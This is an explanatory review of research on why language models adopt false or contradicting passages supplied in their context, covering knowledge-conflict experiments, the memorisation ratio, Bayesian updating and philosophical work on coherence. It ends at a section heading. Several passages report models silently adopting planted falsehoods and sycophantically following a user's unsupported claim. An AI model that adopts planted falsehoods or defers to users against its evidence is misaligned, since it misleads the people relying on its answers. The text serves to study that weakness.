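# Why language models adopt false passages: coherence, persuasion, repetition and majority

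## Stored knowledge, contradicting passages and the measurement of adoption

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called parameters. This training also enables the model to answer many factual questions from the question alone. Whatever it can answer this way is its stored knowledge, which research papers mostly call "parametric memory". The parameters have no index in which to look up a fact, so researchers usually find out what a model has stored by asking it.

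Answers can also come from the context, which is all the text the model receives when it is used: the question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any accompanying documents. A user may paste these documents in, or a program may search for them and add them to the context before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. The system turns the user's request into search queries, collects candidate documents, picks out the passages most similar to the request, and ranks them by factors such as credibility, recency and relevance. The model then writes its answer with the remaining passages in its context.

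The main reason to give a model passages is that its stored knowledge is often wrong or out of date. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match needs a passage with the new result. But passages can also introduce errors. In one test case constructed for *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds to the chest and pastes in a document that recommends the wrong procedure.

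Both are contradicting passages, which are supplied texts that support an answer different from the model's stored one. A contradicting passage can be true or false, and a false one is called a misinformed passage. Adoption occurs when the model gives the passage's answer instead of its stored one. Models do this in some cases and keep their stored answer in others, and researchers have spent several years trying to work out which features of the passages determine the outcome. Most of their experiments have the same basic design.

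### The standard experiment

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. One of the questions was "Who was the producer of *The Cardinal*?", about a 1963 film. Most of the questions came from PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 questions on films, books, people and places.

The researchers first asked each question without a passage and recorded the answer. For *The Cardinal*, the recorded answer was Martin Ransohoff, with a short paragraph about his career because the prompt had asked for supporting reasons. ChatGPT gave no answer to 11% of the PopQA questions, and the researchers dropped these because there was no stored answer for a passage to contradict.

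Next they check that the model's answer is stable. Training data can contradict themselves on a point, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls intra-memory conflict and links to unstable answers. If a model would have changed its answer anyway when asked again, a change after reading a passage is weak evidence that the passage caused it. Xie and colleagues showed each model the supporting paragraph it had written, asked the question again, and discarded the cases where the answer changed. That removed 4.7% of the remaining PopQA cases for ChatGPT and 16.6% for a smaller model, Vicuna-33B.

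Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted an answer as stored only if the model gave it under several paraphrases of the prompt and also rejected the alternative. They worried that a model asked "is it X?" tends to agree with whatever X is. Luo and colleagues put each question repeatedly to five current models and kept it only if every model was right at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 142 questions. Such a strict filter keeps the facts the models know best, so if a model then adopts a false passage, that is stronger evidence that the passage overrode stored knowledge.

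To create the contradicting passage, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a paragraph crediting the film to Otto Preminger, then used a separate classifier to confirm that the paragraph supported that answer. Other researchers instead swap one name for another in an existing text, and this difference in method matters a good deal. After all the checks, 7,947 PopQA questions remained for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Because the models were tested on different sets of questions, small differences between their scores deserve little weight.

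Finally, the researchers ask the question again with the passage in the context. They count "Ransohoff" as the stored answer and "Preminger" as adoption, and they need a third category for any other answer.

### The memorisation ratio

The usual summary of the results goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

memorisation ratio = stored answers ÷ (stored answers + passage answers)

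Suppose a researcher runs 100 questions like the one about *The Cardinal*. The model gives its stored answer 30 times, the passage's answer 60 times, and "uncertain" 10 times. The ratio is 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or 33%. If the researcher had counted the uncertain replies in the denominator, it would be 30%.

A three-point gap hardly matters, but the gap widens as models hedge more. When Xie and colleagues gave two contradicting passages to Google's PaLM 2 on yes-or-no reasoning questions, it answered "uncertain" 22.6% of the time. The published ratio, which leaves out those replies, was 18.1%, but stored answers made up only about 14% of all replies. Some newer models still hedge often. In one condition of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), 25.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies matched neither answer, compared with at most 6% for the four other models. The ratio is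 therefore hard to interpret unless the share of discarded replies is also reported.

A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may score low because it defers to the passage or because it never had the original answer. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that the smaller ones almost never named a book's real author when the prompt contained a false one. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time even without a false statement in the prompt, so their low scores reflect a lack of stored answers, although they look like complete deference.

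Longpre and colleagues tried to guard against this by using only questions that the model had answered correctly before they altered the passage. But the model was given the unaltered passage with those questions, so it could have taken the answers from there. Later researchers asked their questions without a passage, which is a better check of whether the model already knew the answers.

### What the format and the instruction change

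A free-text reply can contain both names, as in "The passage credits Preminger, but the producer was Ransohoff." To avoid scoring such replies, Xie and colleagues turned the final step into a multiple-choice question with the stored answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain" as the options. This makes scoring trivial but rules out replies that point out the disagreement, which may be the most useful ones a model could give. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) keeps free text and sorts replies into "follow", "resist" and "neither", where "neither" covers hedges, multiple answers and new errors.

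Luo and colleagues asked for a letter and a justification of two to four sentences, then checked whether the justification mentioned any conflict. Only about a third did. The justifications distinguish two kinds of adoption that look the same from the letter alone. In silent adoption, the model gives the passage's answer and mentions no problem. In flagged adoption, it gives the passage's answer but points out the tension, so a reader at least knows there is something to check. When the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format and asked for a piece of work based on the false document, the responses varied more, in ways a letter could not record. GPT-5.4 mostly did the work and was the most likely to correct the claim along the way, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others.

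Instructions have an even larger effect than format. Jeripity Venkata paired each of 100 PopQA questions with a one-sentence document containing a wrong answer, then gave five models the same documents under two sets of instructions. When told to answer based only on the document, all five models gave its answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

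A rate of 100% under "only the document" is therefore almost no evidence of susceptibility. "Preminger" is the correct response to that instruction whatever the model has stored, so the experiment measured obedience. The low rates under "your own knowledge" also partly reflect obedience to the instruction. But models do not always follow that instruction. Sun and colleagues also told models to rely on their own knowledge, and GPT-5.2 chose its stored answer 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with it but only 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jeripity Venkata's documents were single sentences under an explicit warning, whereas Sun and colleagues supplied full passages from datasets in which the rival answer was itself defensible.

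Even wording that carries no instruction can have a larger effect than the one under study. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a false statement about a country's capital in the prompt and varied only how the question was phrased. The share of answers that Qwen3-14B gave from stored knowledge differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question-and-answer form and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". On matters of opinion, models also lean towards whatever view the prompt expresses, so Triedman and Shmatikov wrote six neutral templates before testing how arguments shifted nine models. Comparing adoption rates from papers with different prompts therefore requires considerable care.

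### Adoption and belief

Adoption is a fact about the model's output. Showing that the model now believes Preminger produced the film would take separate evidence.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three tests of whether a model believes a fact. The model should use the fact in related tasks that don't ask about it directly, it should keep to the fact when challenged, and its internal activity should resemble its activity on facts it learned in ordinary training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts through a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions for each fact. The model passed the first test on most kinds of fact, using the false facts when it wrote code or made estimates. It did badly on the other two tests. It often abandoned the facts under pressure, and its internal activity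 differed from its activity on genuine knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, got a similar result on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also used a technique that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, and found that terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their level when the prompt contained no false fact.

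*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that internal probes for truth may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead. It would also be too strong to claim that text in the context never alters belief. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a system prompt telling a model that it is Qwen, a different company's model, appears under normal circumstances to change what the model takes to be true about itself. Most of the experiments on contradicting passages leave open whether the model's beliefs changed, because the researchers recorded answers and ran none of these tests.

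### When the stored answer is the wrong one

Otto Preminger did produce *The Cardinal*, so the stored answer was wrong. A model that switched to "Preminger" after reading the passage would have corrected its error.

Stored answers are often wrong. In tests by Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT without a passage answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrongly, about as many as it got right, and GPT-4 answered 48.7% wrongly. Many PopQA questions are about obscure films and minor public figures, and newer models still get many of them wrong. On a sample of 450 questions balanced between obscure and famous subjects, Jeripity Venkata found accuracies from 40% for DeepSeek V3 to 62% for GPT-5.5. Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers in their experiment because, they reasoned, a wrong answer is stored just as a right one is. They built the contradicting passage around the true answer when the stored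 one was wrong, and around a false answer when it was right. Their PopQA adoption rates therefore combine corrections with deceptions and don't measure gullibility alone.

*Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for false and true passages separately. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 18.1% when its stored answer was right and the passages were false, and 50.7% when its stored answer was wrong and the passages were true. Leaving other replies aside, it adopted about 82% of the falsehoods and 49% of the corrections. Pooling the two in equal numbers would have given an adoption rate of about 66% and hidden this difference.

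It is doubtful that this asymmetry is general. In the same experiments FLAN-T5-XL, a much weaker model, kept its right answers slightly more often than its wrong ones. Jeripity Venkata tested whether the five newer models kept wrong answers more often than right ones and found no significant difference in four of them, while Llama 4 Maverick kept its right answers more often. That test is not a clean replication, because the contradicting answer was another name drawn at random from the same category and was therefore almost always false. A model that adopted it on a question it had got wrong usually replaced one error with another.

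Some recent test sets are designed to avoid mixing questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) uses only questions where the model gave a wrong answer and stood by it when asked. Luo and colleagues used only questions that the models reliably got right. A model that adopted every passage would seem good at accepting correction on the first kind of test, if the passages were accurate, but would fail every item on the second.

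## When a contradicting passage deserves to be believed

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available when the model answers, whether or not the new answer is correct. The model can't check which answer is correct, and credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong one. A model that switches from Ransohoff to Preminger after seeing only an unsigned sentence naming Preminger ends up with the right producer, but only by luck.

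Under this standard, adopting a false passage can be reasonable. A model that knows little about a minor politician makes no mistake in reasoning when it takes a wrong birth year from a usually careful encyclopedia. It is a mistake, though, to drop a well-supported answer because a stranger asserts a different one, even if the stranger turns out to be right. The separate adoption rates that Jin and colleagues reported for falsehoods and corrections therefore measure how often ChatGPT ended up right, but judging its reasoning would also require knowing how much support each passage offered.

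### How far a passage should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising an estimate in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much support is enough. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the passage = odds before the passage × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a contradicting passage if its claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

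Suppose a model gives its stored answer a probability of 95% and the only rival answer 5%, so the odds on the rival are 1 to 19. The model then reads a passage supporting the rival, and such a passage is eight times as likely to appear if the rival is true as if it is false. The odds become 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8 ÷ 27, or about 30%. The model should now be much less confident in its stored answer but should still give it. If a second passage of the same strength comes from an independent source, the odds rise to 64 to 19, or about 77%, and the model should switch. If the second passage is a copy of the first, the probability stays at about 30%, because the copy would have been there whether the rival was true or false.

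The more confident a model is in its stored answer, the more evidence it needs to justify switching. If its confidence is 95%, the passages need a combined likelihood ratio above 19. At 99% the ratio must be above 99, and at 60% it only has to be above 1.5. The same passage can therefore justify a switch on one question and not on another. Multiple-choice experiments also miss much of the change in confidence, because a model that correctly raised its confidence in the passage's answer from 5% to 30% picks the same letter as a model that ignored the passage.

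Knowing that the ratio is eight is the hard part, because the ratio depends on how people come to write such passages and how the passages reach the model. The text itself contains only clues about these.

### Copies, shared origins and majorities

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the point about copies while discussing how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. When sources X and Y both assert a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by a second factor:

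probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

A blind follower always agrees with X, whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 ÷ 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats only 80% of what X says but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong, because the factor is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector" and gives the example of a rumour, which is no more credible the fourth time you hear it.

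Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen when Y reached the claim independently, as a second eyewitness does, or heard it from X and checked it. Suppose a newspaper reprints 80% of a news agency's true stories but, because its editors check them, only 40% of the false ones. A true story is then twice as likely to be reprinted as a false one, so a reprint would raise the probability of the claim in the example above from 30% to about 46%.

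*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that his principle about non-independent sources is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The newspaper case suggests one reason to apply the principle cautiously. Although the story came entirely from the agency, the decision to print it still carried information, whereas a program that duplicates a paragraph adds none. Experiments can test whether models discount copies in practice.

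Two sources can also share an error when neither drew on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that make separate judgements go wrong together, including shared evidence and shared methods. For example, two film websites could list the same wrong credits because both took them from one faulty database.

This weakens the case for counting sources, which goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

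If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Three copies of one of these sources are right or wrong together, so their majority is right 70% of the time. If three independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

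The 78.4% averages over unanimous and split votes, but a unanimous vote is stronger evidence. On a two-way question, a source with 70% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. In a two-to-one split, two opposing sources cancel out, leaving the majority with the evidence of a single source. Three unanimous sources have a combined ratio of about 12.7. If the model's stored answer has a 95% probability of being correct, a contradicting answer reaches 11% after winning a split vote and 40% after a unanimous one, so neither vote should overturn the stored answer. Condorcet's theorem doesn't account for stored knowledge, and a model that always sides with the majority of its passages discards that evidence.

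The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a tension between Condorcet's assumptions. Independence is plausible if we look only at cases with the same common causes, such as all the questions on which one hoax is circulating. But the typical source may be wrong on more than half of those questions, and then a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

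### Coherence as a sign of truth

A coherent passage is better evidence than a garbled one only if true passages are coherent more often than false ones. If 90% of the true passages on a subject are coherent and 30% of the false ones are, coherence has a likelihood ratio of 3. If fluent falsehoods become easy to write and the 30% rises to 90%, the ratio falls to 1. In the worked example, the passage had a likelihood ratio of 8 and raised the claim's probability to 30%. If a factor of 3 in that ratio came from coherence, the passage would raise the probability to only 12% without it.

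The philosopher Don Fallis made this argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), saying that realistic fakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. *Real Fakes* explains his analogy with snakes. The colouring of a venomous coral snake is a weaker warning in a place where harmless king snakes look much the same. *Real Fakes* extends the argument to news reports and scientific papers, but only when the fakes are relevant to the subject and convincing to the reader. A lot of well-written false health advice doesn't necessarily make a coherent passage about film credits less trustworthy, and a reader who can spot the fakes loses less information than one who can't.

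Scientific writing offers some evidence that polish has this effect when it is easy to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, then checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of a language model's help, but with a worse chance among papers that did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

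However, the study measured complexity and publication rather than coherence and truth, and the software that flagged assisted papers used only their abstracts. The study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how far it applies to coherence in false passages. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) examines a similar loss in job applications and simulates a labour market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Even before language models, Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

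Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether coherence indicates truth. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by fitting together with other beliefs. Olsson (2002) mentions an obvious difficulty early in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*: a well-composed novel is highly coherent and usually not true. C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 work shaped the later debate, had an answer for the case of several witnesses. If unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the best explanation is that it is true, because they could have told so many false stories that they would hardly have chosen the same one. Their agreement is worthless as evidence if they settled on the story beforehand.

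Olsson's exact condition for independence is that, once we know whether the reported facts are true, learning what one witness said must not change what we expect another to say. He also agrees with Lewis, against the coherentist Laurence BonJour, that each report must carry at least some weight by itself. For two witnesses who make the same claim, this follows from the odds form, because two independent reports with ratios of 1 have a combined ratio of 1.

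Even under both conditions, the more coherent of two sets of reports is not always more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two proofs of this. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) constructed two sets of three claims. The first set is more probable at one level of source reliability, and the second is more probable at a higher level. A measure of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, so its ranking of the two sets is the same at both levels and must be wrong at one. Olsson (2005) reached a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

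Some philosophers accept these proofs and defend a weaker connection. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost all the established measures of coherence gave the more probable set a higher score in most cases. That seems enough for everyday use, where coherence doesn't have to be a perfect guide. Other philosophers reject a premise of the proofs. Michael Huemer, for example, disputes the formal definition of independence.

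A single passage is a worse case than any of these, because one author wrote all its sentences and could make them fit. Their agreement is the kind that Lewis dismissed. Extra detail can also make a story more coherent but less probable. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, yet all three claims can't be more probable than the first two alone. Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison ignores the reports themselves, and that a longer story can become more probable once we take into account that another source reported the extra claim. Their reply doesn't apply when the same author adds the detail, because no other source has reported it.

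### When favouring prior knowledge is a bias

In a footnote, Olsson recalls an example about a dead dog. Two independent witnesses say that witchcraft killed it. Of two other equally reliable witnesses, one blames cancer and the other pneumonia. Their accounts agree less closely but don't contradict each other. The witchcraft story is still less likely because it was so improbable to begin with.

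Under Bayes' rule, a model should therefore favour an answer that fits well-founded knowledge. If a model is 95% confident in its stored answer and reads one passage for it and one against, each with a likelihood ratio of eight, the passages cancel out and the model should give its stored answer. An observer who considered only the two equally good passages might wrongly call this confirmation bias.

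The bias is counting prior knowledge twice. This is easy to do because an implausible claim is also a legitimate reason to doubt its source. Suppose half of all sources always report the truth and the other half pick one of two possible answers at random. If a source reports an answer with a prior probability of 5%, the chance that it is a truthful source drops from 50% to 9%. If it reports the 95% answer, that chance rises to 66%.

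A report of a likely answer and a report of an unlikely one have the same likelihood ratio of 3, because the source reports the true answer 75% of the time and the false one 25% of the time. A report of the unlikely answer should therefore raise that answer's probability from 5% to about 14%. A reader who first lowers the probability that the source is reliable to 9%, and then uses that lower figure to weigh the report, gets only 6%, having counted the claim's implausibility twice.

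A model can also be more confident than its record justifies. Confidence of 95% is justified if the model is right on about 95% of the questions it answers with that confidence. Jeripity Venkata found that current models still get many PopQA questions wrong. If a model is right half the time and there is one rival answer, a single passage with a likelihood ratio of eight should raise the rival's probability to 89%. A model that behaves as though it started from 95% will reject corrections it should accept. For facts that change, such as who the football world champions are, confidence should also fall as the training data age. A measured preference for evidence that matches a model's stored answers is therefore hard to call a bias without knowing how reliable those answers were.

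### Whether models follow the rules

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that were current in 2024, against four Bayesian norms. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, irrelevant evidence should leave it alone, and stronger evidence should raise it more than weaker evidence. The researchers took questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, supplied different kinds of passage, and recorded the answers along with the confidence that the models stated. GPT-4o gave these results on the science questions:

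| Passage supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting text from the dataset | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| The same text with every sentence altered to conflict | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| The supporting text plus conflicting versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Supporting text for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% |

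The models followed the first norm. On the second, only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by a statistically significant amount when the evidence conflicted. They broke the third, and on the science questions an irrelevant passage lowered both models' confidence more than a conflicting one did. Passages from an entirely different field lowered it less. Kim and colleagues also criticize the models for being about as confident after mixed evidence as after purely supporting evidence. That seems too strict, because the mixed passages contained twice as much supporting as opposing material, so a good reasoner's confidence could also rise after reading them.

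The test of the second norm has a deeper problem, because the norm concerns confidence in one fixed claim, whereas the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave. When GPT-3.5 read conflicting working for the mathematics problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. A model that followed the norm, becoming less confident in its own answer and adopting the false one, would produce the same figures.

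For the fourth norm, the researchers varied the quality of passages that all contained the right answer, for example by attributing them to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post. The models stated higher confidence with the stronger versions, but in some comparisons they gave more right answers with the less credible source or the less detailed text.

Newer models also respond to the apparent strength of evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly, and added a claim endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models chose that option more often when the source's stated past accuracy was higher, and apparently credible sources influenced them far more than a user's own opinion did. Both differences are in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, though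 the experiment didn't test whether they were the right size. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify unless users are better informed than the third parties.

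## Coherence: fluent and internally consistent passages

In 2023, Xie and colleagues concluded that models tend to keep their stored answer when the contradicting passage is an existing text with one name swapped for another, but tend to adopt a contradicting passage that a language model wrote from scratch. Later papers often repeat both conclusions. The researchers attributed the difference to coherence. This is plausible, but "coherence" can mean at least four things, and the two kinds of passage also differ in ways unrelated to it.

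### Four senses of coherence

A passage has fluent wording if its sentences are grammatical and natural. It is free of internal contradiction if no statement in it conflicts with another. Its details fit its claim when they are what a reader would expect if the claim were true. The passage fits world knowledge if it agrees with what the reader already knows.

Xie and colleagues replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" to make the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." They then asked ChatGPT for the capital of the USA, and it answered Washington D.C. The sentence is fluent enough and doesn't contradict itself, since a capital called London could have a monument to George Washington. But the monument is a detail about a different city, so the sentence fails the third test. It also fails the fourth.

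Their example of a coherent passage, which ChatGPT wrote on request, describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. The prose is smooth and no sentence conflicts with another, although it is a little odd that the kingdom has an official government website. The details fit a capital: a royal palace, the seat of government, museums and galleries. The passage contradicts world knowledge at least as badly as the sentence about London does, so the clearest difference between the two examples is how well the details fit the claim.

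That fit is hard to separate from world knowledge, because a reader who had never heard of the Washington Monument would find nothing wrong with the sentence about London. Falsehood is easier to separate from internal contradiction because, as *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out, a false statement may be internally coherent. A passage that contradicts stored knowledge can conflict with it on one point or on many. Accepting that Otto Preminger produced *The Cardinal* means revising one film credit, whereas accepting that Néma is the French capital means revising a good deal of geography and history.

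### Swapped names

Longpre and colleagues made their contradicting passages with software that found the answer in a text and replaced every mention of it with another answer of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. In another, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaced Saint Peter at the gates of heaven.

Human raters judged whether each new name was a grammatical replacement. They accepted 84% of these swaps, compared with 98% of the original texts. When the researchers drew the new names from a large database according to popularity, the raters accepted 98%. Most swapped passages were therefore fluent, but the new name fit the rest of the passage less well.

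The main model in these tests was T5, a Google model that the researchers had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. It rarely kept to a memorised answer unless that answer had appeared in its training set. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The passages had the same kind of damage in all three cases, so the damage can't explain the difference.

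Training explains a lot of this. T5 kept its stored answer more often if the passages in training had been poor matches for the questions, and hardly ever if they had always contained the answer. A model that often sees useless passages in training is likely to learn to ignore them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested similar name swaps on a model trained to read several passages at once. The model kept its stored answer less than 3.6% of the time on one set of questions and less than 8.5% on another. A passage with a swapped name can evidently be very effective at displacing the stored answer if the model has learned to rely on passages.

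Cruder changes to a passage did make T5 more resistant in one kind of case. Longpre and colleagues also swapped in answers of the wrong type, so that one passage, for example, said the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven. Raters accepted only 16% of these substitutions. When a name replaced a date or a number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. When one kind of name replaced another, it followed the passage more often, even though the result was absurd.

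### Passages written from scratch

Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names in a passage made the falsehood too easy to detect, so they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting it. A classifier checked both these passages and the paragraph the tested model had written to support its own answer, and the researchers dropped any question where either text did not clearly support its answer. In a hand check of 200 examples, the classifier was right 99% of the time. Its check of the new passages removed about a tenth of ChatGPT's remaining PopQA questions and half of Vicuna-33B's.

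The eight models were ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Qwen-7B, and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. For comparison, the researchers took each model's own supporting paragraph and replaced the name of the answer with another. Given only this edited passage, the models often kept their stored answers despite instructions to use the passage. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did this most often. Given only a newly written passage, the models mostly adopted its answer.

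The paper presents these single-passage results in a chart. The closest figures that it prints come from a test with two contradicting passages and nothing on the other side. ChatGPT wrote some of these passages, and others were human-written texts, taken from Wikipedia for PopQA and from annotators' lists of facts for StrategyQA:

| Model | Memorisation ratio, PopQA | Memorisation ratio, StrategyQA |
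|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

On PopQA the models adopted the contradicting passage's answer in the great majority of cases, though the figures don't separate ChatGPT's writing from the human texts. Results were less uniform on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, where the two Vicuna models kept many of their answers. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a fresh passage. In 34 of them the passage was ambiguous, the question was a matter of common sense, or the question's wording strongly suggested the answer. So world knowledge still limited how much a well-written passage could sway the models, at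 least on facts that hardly anyone would dispute.

The two kinds of passage may have come with different questions. Xie and colleagues describe replacing mentions of the correct answer, which a model's own paragraph would normally contain only if the model had answered correctly. The swapped passages were then presumably false, whereas many of the fresh ones corrected the model's errors. This difference is unlikely to explain the result for ChatGPT, because Jin and colleagues found that it adopted falsehoods more readily than corrections.

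Xie and colleagues also found that the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models resisted name swaps more than the smaller ones did, and they suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherence. But larger models may simply have firmer stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar trend across 31 models when the contradicting text was a single plain sentence, with no surrounding details to clash with it. The rank correlation between a model's size and its tendency to give the stored answer was 0.53.

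### Fragments and bare answers

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues tested the effect of splitting a passage into separate facts. StrategyQA suits this test because its questions need several facts. For example, to say whether a basketball game could be finished within the Six-Day War, you need the length of both. The researchers normally merged such facts into one passage. Here they gave ChatGPT two opposing passages, noted which one it followed, and then split that one into separate facts while leaving the other whole. ChatGPT switched to the intact passage in 38.2% of cases.

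The facts hadn't changed, so their presentation seems to have mattered. The researchers conclude that models are poor at integrating fragments. It is harder to say which sense of coherence mattered, because splitting the passage removed the links between the facts and also required ChatGPT to infer that they belonged together. The figure also needs a baseline, since some answers might have changed if ChatGPT had been asked again with both passages intact.

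In their other test, they gave ChatGPT two PopQA passages, one that agreed with its stored answer and one that contradicted it, and cut one of them down to a bare answer. ChatGPT gave the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were whole, but only 18.8% of the time when the contradicting passage was cut. Cutting the agreeing passage made almost no difference. ChatGPT gave its stored answer 42.7% of the time before that cut and 43.9% after it.

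Cutting the passage to a bare answer removed every reason and supporting detail as well as making it shorter, so the drop to 18.8% can't be attributed to length alone. A bare answer also isn't incoherent, because it has no details that could agree or conflict with each other. The result also depends on the opposing passage being full length, because models often adopt a single plain sentence when nothing in the context opposes it.

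### Length

Fouilhé and colleagues offer a better test of length on newer models. They replaced a one-sentence falsehood, such as a wrong capital for Poland, with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (the word pieces in which models process text) that elaborated the same falsehood. The probability of the false answer rose on all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57.

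To test whether extra text alone would do this, they kept the single sentence and put a similar amount of prose about plant cells between it and the question. The effect varied widely between models. Adoption rose from 29% to 93% for Pythia 2.8B, an older model, but fell by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 for the smallest Ministral 3 base model. Length can't be the general explanation, because irrelevant text often reduced adoption while a relevant passage always increased it. But the relevant passage added fluency, supporting details and further mentions of the claim all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

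A variation on the plant-cell test nearly isolates the effect of details that point away from a false claim. The researchers filled the gap with Wikipedia text about the country, with its capital's name removed. Like the London sentence, the resulting passage surrounds a false claim with true details. According to the paper's main text, this filler suppressed the false answer in nearly all sizes of Pythia, but an appendix reports no apparent influence.

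### Machine authorship and completeness

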